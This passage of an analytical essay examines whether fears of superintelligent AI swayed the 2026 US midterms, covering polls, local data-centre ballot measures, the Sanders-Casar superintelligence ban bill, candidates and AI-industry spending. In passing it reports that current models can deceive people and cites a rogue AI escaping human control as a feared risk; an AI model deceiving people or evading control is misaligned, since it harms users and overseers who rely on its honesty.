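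The parties' records in Congress also gave voters little basis for choosing between them on superintelligence. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that used votes and public statements to rate every sitting member from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (a booster). The average Republican and the average Democrat scored close together on safety, the category nearest to superintelligence, and on jobs, regulation and national security. They were far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

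Voters apparently did see a difference between the parties on data centres. A post-election survey by Hart Research gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among voters in battleground districts, up from no advantage for either party in August, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). These voters also said, by 56% to 20%, that Trump and the Republicans put data centres ahead of the American people. The figures come from a memo by Climate Power, which advocates running data centres on clean energy and may have been selective in what it published. Still, the 21-point lead is much larger than the 2-point gap AP-NORC found on AI. Part of the difference may come from the polls' different populations and dates, and part from voters seeing data centres and AI as separate issues.

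Some individual races differed from the national picture, with one candidate plainly tougher on AI than the other. But Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reported that by August candidates in both parties were hurrying to distance themselves from data centres. This made it harder for voters to tell them apart even on that issue.

### Which way the votes would have gone

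There was one good reason to expect AI fears to help Democrats. Only 31% of adults in AP-NORC's survey approved of how Trump was handling AI, and he had just backed letting AI companies police themselves. Voters who wanted to punish him for that could vote against his party even if they didn't think the Democrats had a better plan. But most people who disapproved of Trump on AI presumably disapproved of him on other issues too and would have voted against Republicans anyway.

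The same problem affects the exit polls. CBS News reported that most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats, but on its own this is weak evidence that data centres won the Democrats any votes. In the CBS exit poll, 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans were opposed. If the electorate had equal numbers of each and everyone voted for their own party, Democrats would win opponents of data centres by 58% to 42%, even though the issue had changed no votes.

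The lean would probably be smaller for superintelligence. The same calculation using each party's support for the Sanders bill gives a split of 53% to 47%.

We can estimate how much difference a small group of AI voters would make. Suppose that 1% of voters decided on AI, that they split 60 to 40 between the parties, and that without AI they would have split evenly. Out of every 1,000 voters, 10 decided on AI. Six of them voted for one party and four for the other, when it would have been five each. The winning party's margin grows by 2 votes in 1,000, or 0.2 percentage points. In general, the shift is

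*s* × (*m* − *m*₀)

where *s* is the share of voters who decided on AI, *m* is the margin by which they favoured one party, and *m*₀ is the margin by which they would have favoured it anyway.

| Share deciding on AI | How they voted | How they would have voted otherwise | Shift in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60–40 | 50–50 | 0.2 points |
| 3% | 60–40 | 50–50 | 0.6 points |
| 3% | 80–20 | 50–50 | 1.8 points |
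| 23% | 60–40 | 50–50 | 4.6 points |
| 23% | 60–40 | 58–42 | 0.9 points |

In NBC's figures, 23% of voters called AI and data centres crucial. If these voters had started out evenly divided and all decided their vote on that issue, the effect would have been large. But if they already leaned Democratic, as opponents of data centres do, most of that effect disappears.

Democrats led by 7 points in voting intention for Congress in Cygnal's August *Poll* (2026). A shift of 0.2 points could decide a very close district, but it is tiny compared with that lead. Cygnal had listed data centres among the forces shaping the electorate in the same poll, so the firm doesn't seem to have set out to dismiss the issue.

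These calculations leave out turnout. Each person who voted only because they feared AI would add one vote to a party's margin, while each person who switched sides would change it by two. No published evidence seems to exist on whether fear of AI brought more people to the polls.

### The votes on data centres

The strongest evidence that AI mattered on November 3 comes from local ballot measures. In the count that Mills used, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped developers. Lundry, whose website tracked the measures, counted 47 across 10 states, and the restrictive side won 46. The totals evidently differ because the counts include different measures.

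Most of the contests weren't close. Across Lundry's 47 measures, the restrictive side took 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn the rezoning of some 546 acres for data centres, even though the developer's deal had reportedly fallen through months earlier. The restrictive side lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of the 430 voters rejected a measure that didn't mention data centres but would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the approval of large industrial projects.

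These votes had real consequences, unlike answers to a survey, but they took place where the issue was already contentious. In Wilmington, residents had gathered signatures to force the vote, and towns where nobody objected to a data centre had no reason to hold a vote. The average measure drew about 5,500 votes, so the results are also weak evidence about the national electorate.

The larger difficulty is that people oppose data centres for many reasons unrelated to superintelligence. In TrueDot's survey, the leading worry was higher electricity bills, at 23%. Harms from AI and strain on the power grid were each at 15%, and water use was at 13%. "Harms from AI" could mean anything from lost jobs to human extinction.

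In an August University of Massachusetts survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed data centres in their communities. When opponents explained why in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned environmental damage, such as the loss of scarce water, and 15% mentioned their quality of life, including noise (Talking Points Memo, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 2026). Critics quoted in PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* worried about falling property values. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, listed land use, local control and energy bills.

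Asking about different locations can also separate local objections from fear of AI. Stockton University asked New Jersey voters about data centres nationally, in their state and in their own town. They split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. A superintelligent AI would be just as dangerous if companies trained it in Nevada, so someone who opposes data centres out of fear of superintelligence should oppose them everywhere. At least 25% of these voters opposed data centres in their town but not nationally, so they must object mostly to living near one.

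People's views on data centres are an imperfect guide to their views on superintelligence. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) cites a CNBC poll in which nearly 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% wanted a pause, but only 29% would support a data centre within 10 miles of their home. At least about a quarter of these supporters therefore wanted development to continue but didn't support having a data centre nearby.

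The wording of the measures also affected the results. Advisory votes on whether people wanted data centres averaged 81% against them, and votes on specific projects averaged 79% against. Votes on procedural rules that didn't mention data centres, such as adopting township zoning, averaged 51%.

AI itself may still have mattered. Strategists and pollsters in both parties told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that voters linked data centres to general fears about AI and Big Tech, as well as to electricity, water and farmland. In Buchanan's focus groups, people described data centres as "soulless" buildings where nobody works, and some wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor on the Newsweek panel, argued that wider anxieties about AI influenced how people saw the facilities. Some people may have voted against data centres, which a town council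 can block, because they had no way to vote against AI itself.

But Persily also noted that Democratic and Republican areas voted much the same way on these measures, which makes it less likely that the measures moved votes between the parties. A Republican could vote against a planned data centre and for the Republican candidate on the same ballot. According to CBS News, most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area and predominantly voted for their party's candidates.

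### Whether Tech.co was right

The Democratic victory has more obvious explanations than opposition to superintelligence. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), a survey of about 80,000 voters, most named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue. About four in ten said they were using their vote for Congress to express opposition to Trump, and just under two in ten to express support for him. CBS News (2026) found that people who thought the economy was bad voted Democratic, as did those whose finances had worsened over two years, a larger group than before.

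Data centres may have added to this. The Massachusetts researchers think Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry contributed to their losses. Reason makes a similar case, noting that anger about data centres feeds into anger about prices. In Ohio, where data centres were an issue in the Senate race, voters who opposed a local data centre backed the Democratic winner, according to CBS News (2026), though this result has the same problem as the national one.

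Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were AI boosters. This is evidence that boosting AI lost votes only if boosters made up a clearly smaller share of the Republicans who kept their seats, and Newsweek gave no figure for them. There is also some evidence against an effect, since Democrats who led their advertising with data centres tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, as Reason acknowledged. This may be because their opponents had turned against data centres too, or because campaigns advertised most in the hardest races.

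If data centres did help Democrats, Mousicos was right that AI-related worries could influence the midterms, but the article gave a different reason, opposition to superintelligent AI. Few voters made AI of any kind their main reason for voting, the public didn't clearly prefer either party on it, and the two parties' supporters had fairly similar views on superintelligence. Nobody can show that opposition to superintelligence had no effect, because no published survey seems to have asked the same people about superintelligence and about what decided their vote. My best guess from these figures is that it moved the vote by a few tenths of a point at most, which might matter in a race close enough for a recount but not for control of Congress in a year like this one.

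## Whether candidates took up the issue

Web searches found no candidate who cited the Bryson Gillette survey. Tech.co reported it four days before the election, when many people had already voted and campaigns had little time to use a new figure. But at least one nominee in a battleground district called for a pause on AI development, and others campaigned on data centres or promised to regulate AI.

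### The bill to ban superintelligence

On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Axios, Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. MeriTalk reported that he introduced the bill that day, but his office called it "forthcoming legislation" in a press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The two lawmakers unveiled the bill on September 23, about a week before the Bryson Gillette survey. Data for Progress, which found 68% support for the proposal, had polled voters after the announcement but before the bill was unveiled.

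The bill defines superintelligence by how capable a system is and by how much harm it could do. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

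This covers more than the survey's definition, because a system could match people at a broad range of tasks without being smarter than them at nearly everything. It might even cover Astra, a model OpenAI released on the day of the announcement. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, a term for AI that can reason about as well as a human. A regulator who agreed with him might have to treat Astra as banned superintelligence. The bill's final text seems to define superintelligence more narrowly. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes it as covering only systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks.

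The ban would be permanent and would apply to any "person or entity", whereas Bryson Gillette asked only about companies. The bill would also pause work on less capable systems. Stan reports that the pause would cover AI trained with 10^25 or more computing operations, a threshold that OpenAI probably passed with GPT-4 in 2023, by outside estimates. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president could therefore prolong it by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by quickly issuing a few weak rules.

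After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit their plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolving the company.

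Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. This provision could matter more to the companies than the bill's more prominent ones. Today's models can already deceive people, so a strict reading could ban AI that millions of voters use. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, but its reach would depend largely on how the new department interpreted "deceive".

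Some people who build AI supported the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and objected to taking the gamble. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who also supported the bill, thought the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. Not everyone who worried about superintelligence supported a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

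The bill still had no number when Roll Call reported on it, and web searches found no later hearing or vote. Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. An earlier Sanders bill, U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), went to the Commerce Committee in March. It would halt new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The halt would therefore be a way to put pressure on the industry as well as to deal with a local nuisance.

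### What candidates proposed

Few of the candidates best known for their positions on AI proposed anything that would stop companies from building superintelligent AI.

| Candidate | Race | Position on AI | Would it stop companies building superintelligent AI? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Lawrence (Democrat) | US House, Michigan's 7th district | Pause AI models and data centres | Yes, during the pause | Won |
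| Scott Wiener (Democrat) | US House, San Francisco | Led the passage of California's AI safety law | No | Won |
| Alex Bores (Democrat) | US House primary, Manhattan | Sponsored New York's AI safety law and promised to regulate AI in Congress | No | Lost |
| Josh Shapiro (Democrat) | Governor of Pennsylvania | Became more sceptical of data centres | No | Won |
| Greg Abbott (Republican) | Governor of Texas | Became more sceptical of data centres | No | Lost |

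Lawrence's campaign comes closest to testing whether a candidate could run on the worries in the survey. He co-founded the Sunrise Movement, a climate campaign group, and won the Democratic nomination in August partly by appealing to fears about data centres, according to Common Dreams. On September 10, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Lawrence posted a video calling for a pause on both AI models and data centre construction. He argued that even a 5% chance of disaster was too great, giving as examples someone releasing a bioweapon, authoritarians using AI to entrench their power, and a rogue AI hacker bringing down the economy.

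Only the last of these clearly involves AI escaping human control. Lawrence also thought AI could bring tremendous benefits, and blamed competition between companies for the danger. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic would not slow down while they had to fight for market share, and that only the federal government could step in. A voter could agree with all of this without having thought about superintelligence.

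William Lawrence beat Tom Barrett, a one-term Republican who had taken the Lansing-area seat from the Democrats in 2024, apparently by a narrow margin. The lead changed hands during the count, as WJR's *Mike Bouchard Jr. Concedes to Christina Hines* (2026) reported, and late-counted votes decided the race. The Associated Press' *Democrat William Lawrence wins election to U.S. House* (2026) called it on the afternoon of November 4.

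Lawrence's victory is good evidence that a candidate can call for an AI pause and still win a battleground seat, but much weaker evidence that the call helped. Democrats did well across the country, and Barrett had never had to beat an incumbent because the previous Democratic representative had left the seat to run for the Senate. Barrett was also one of the first House Republicans to break with Trump over the war in Iran, according to CBS News' *Progressive William Lawrence beats GOP Rep. Tom Barrett in key Michigan district* (2026). The race was close enough that a small number of voters worried about AI, or about almost any other issue, could have decided it.

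As a California state senator, Scott Wiener led the effort to pass the state's AI safety law, SB 53, according to The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress*. The law requires leading developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It doesn't limit how powerful an AI a company can build if the company follows these rules. Wiener won the seat of former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who had endorsed his opponent, city supervisor Connie Chan, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). Chan is also a Democrat, so the result doesn't show whether AI moved votes between the parties.

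Abbott and Shapiro took up the issue through data centres. According to Mills, Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, told the Newsweek webinar that both governors had become more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Mamo thought they were responding to public resistance, though he hadn't seen their internal polling. One of the governors won and the other lost.

Web searches found no Republican nominee who campaigned for a ban on superintelligence, even though 63% of Republicans in the Data for Progress survey supported the Sanders bill. Some Republicans broke with the White House on AI in other ways. Ted Cruz and John Thune joined the Senate negotiations on AI safety in September, and Steve Bannon, a former White House adviser who wasn't a candidate, attended a conference on AI with Sanders.

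### Money for and against regulation

Leading the Future is the AI industry's main super PAC, which means it can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its donors include Brockman and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in announced backing, and its affiliates supported candidates from both parties. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that by late June the PAC had raised more than $100 million and become involved in nearly 30 races. Web searches didn't turn up final national totals for Leading the Future or for the groups that favour regulation.

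Axios described Leading the Future as pushing for rapid development and lighter regulation. The group says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). There is a reasonable case for that position, because following a different AI law in each of 50 states would cost a company a lot in legal fees, possibly without making anybody safer. But Congress had not passed a national law of this kind by the election. Until it does, stopping states from acting would leave companies with very few rules specific to AI.

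The dispute was most expensive in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a former engineer at the data company Palantir, had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. When he ran for Congress in the June Democratic primary, Leading the Future set out to defeat him. Groups partly funded by Anthropic supported him, as did the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, an Anthropic investor.

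City & State (2026) put the spending at roughly $8 million against Bores and $18 million for him. Fortune (2026) put the two AI factions' combined spending at $27 million. Gothamist, using federal election records, counted more than $20 million from groups funded by AI executives, out of more than $39 million in outside spending. The totals probably differ because the outlets counted at different times and included different donors.

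Bores lost to Micah Lasher, a fellow state legislator, by 35% to 39% in an unofficial count with 94% of ballot scanners reporting, according to PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026). His supporters in the AI world outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, so it is hard to argue that the industry bought his defeat. But the former mayor Michael Bloomberg also put $10 million into a group supporting Lasher. Together with the $8 million spent against Bores, that made the two sides about even, so the loss doesn't show that AI safety money is useless either.

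In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them on protecting children, jobs or the environment. Axios didn't think the result would make future candidates afraid to support AI safety. Both Democrats wanted Manhattan voters to see them as independent of the industry. Neither the RAISE Act nor Lasher's speech dealt with whether companies should build superintelligence.

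Leading the Future's support for both parties also helps explain why the average Republican and the average Democrat in Congress had similar records on AI safety, as described in the previous section. A group that wants favourable laws whoever is in power doesn't need a particular party to win. It can help candidates it likes in each party's primaries, and voters in November may then have to choose between two nominees with similar views. At the Newsweek webinar, Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, accused AI industry leaders of playing "both sides of the aisle" so that any rules would be weak. That was his interpretation of their motives, and the industry's money was also divided in the Manhattan race.

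### The case against slowing down

President Trump's main argument against slowing down is that China would gain an advantage. At the United Nations on September 22, he described AI as a race in which "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He may have meant AI in general, since "superintelligence" was his new name for it. He said that the United States was far ahead of China and would stay ahead, and he again opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

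Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. If American companies stopped and Chinese companies didn't, China could overtake them. The United States would have given up an economic and military advantage, and somebody would still have built the dangerous technology.

A pause on the most capable systems could also delay some of the "medical breakthroughs" AI might bring, which Casar himself was excited about. A few years could matter a great deal to a patient with an untreatable disease.

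But the argument about China depends on the assumption that whoever builds superintelligence first will be able to control it. If the 61% in Bryson Gillette's survey are right and humans would keep little or no control, building it first would not be an advantage. A country that is far ahead can also pause briefly with less risk of losing its lead than one that is barely ahead, so Trump's confidence in the American lead weakens the case against a temporary pause. It does less to weaken the case against a permanent ban by one country, because other countries would eventually catch up.

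Sanders pointed out that Ronald Reagan had negotiated nuclear arms control with the Soviet Union, and he urged Trump to seek a treaty limiting AI with China's president, Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, and the sponsors also mention export controls. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wanted a more modest agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

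Inspections would be the difficult part. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't easily tell from outside a building what sort of AI a company is training in it. But the largest training runs need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. I think the two sides most need to persuade each other about inspections, because someone who believes they could work has much less reason to fear that a pause would hand the lead to China.

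In the AP-NORC survey, slightly fewer than half of adults thought it highly important for the government to compete with countries like China on AI, while about 8 in 10 thought the same about keeping AI under human control, Fortune reported. Respondents could rate both as highly important, so the figures don't show which they would give up for the other. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to value competing with China. Republican candidates who supported Trump's position therefore had some reason to think it would appeal to their own voters, even though most adults disapproved of how he was handling AI.

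### Whether both parties avoided the issue

In a September article for the technology site Futurism, *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, Wilkins (2026) argued that neither party would oppose the AI industry, although large majorities of their voters wanted them to.

Wilkins's main evidence on voters was a Politico survey in which more than 2,000 adults imagined that they were developing AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity. Sixty-two percent said they would stop and hope that other laboratories did the same, and 38% said they would carry on. Fifty-five percent of Republicans and 66% of Democrats said they would stop. He took this to mean that an anti-AI candidate for president would beat a pro-AI one by a wide margin.

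The survey can't support that prediction. Respondents had to assume that the warning signs were real, but voters disagree about whether they are. Respondents also said what they would do in a laboratory, where they didn't have to consider the economy, war or their favourite party. Even with human extinction written into the question, more than a third would have carried on, and the majority among Republicans was only 55%.

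The accusation that politicians avoided the subject is too broad. Candidates in both parties distanced themselves from data centres, Democrats ran advertisements about them, and Bores made AI regulation a central part of his campaign. Politicians thinking about the 2028 presidential election also took up AI. Cappelletti reported that Governor Wes Moore of Maryland had announced a plan to regulate it, and that Governor Gavin Newsom of California had signed an order to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies.

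The accusation is closer to the truth on superintelligence. Sanders was still complaining on September 23, six weeks before the election, that "candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). By then, Sanders and Casar had proposed a ban and Lawrence had called for a pause. There is little sign that other candidates followed, and neither party seems to have made superintelligence part of its national campaign.

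Candidates may have avoided the issue because they feared the industry's money. Bores warned that the spending against him would discourage other lawmakers from regulating AI, and a candidate with a small budget couldn't count on help from Anthropic's allies. But low voter interest could be enough to explain the silence. Between 1% and 6% of voters named AI as a leading issue in the surveys discussed earlier, so a campaign that could afford one more advertisement would usually do better to make it about the cost of living. Data centres were easier to campaign on because candidates could oppose a local project and complain about electricity bills.

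Many politicians may also have thought they were following their voters, since most voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred safeguards to a temporary ban. A candidate could give those voters what they wanted by promising safety rules, without ever mentioning superintelligence. Voters who wanted superintelligence banned outright had the most reason to feel ignored, because hardly any candidates supported a ban. They made up around 30% of adults, if Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey is a guide.

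### Since November 3

The winners have so far said little about superintelligence. After his victory, Lawrence said voters had given him a mandate for change, and he named housing, health care, rising costs and economic security as their concerns. According to WJR's *From Organizer to Congressman* (2026), he planned to focus on lowering costs. He didn't present the pause as the reason he won, though he may still support it.

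Web searches found no new bill on superintelligence since the election, and no promise from the leaders of either party to hold a vote on one. Some people around the campaigns doubted that politicians were ready. When asked at the Newsweek webinar how politicians should respond to workers' fears about AI, Mamo said he didn't think "we have a robust policy response" yet. He also warned against treating local opposition to data centres as a national mandate, because some places want the investment. Penniman wanted Congress to "go big" and create an agency that could evaluate AI systems before companies release them. The agency would resemble the department in the Sanders bill, but he didn't call for a ban.

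The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and bills that haven't passed by then lapse. Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs in a Congress that Democrats control, which should at least make it easier to get a hearing. Passing the bill would be much harder, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump could veto this one. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.
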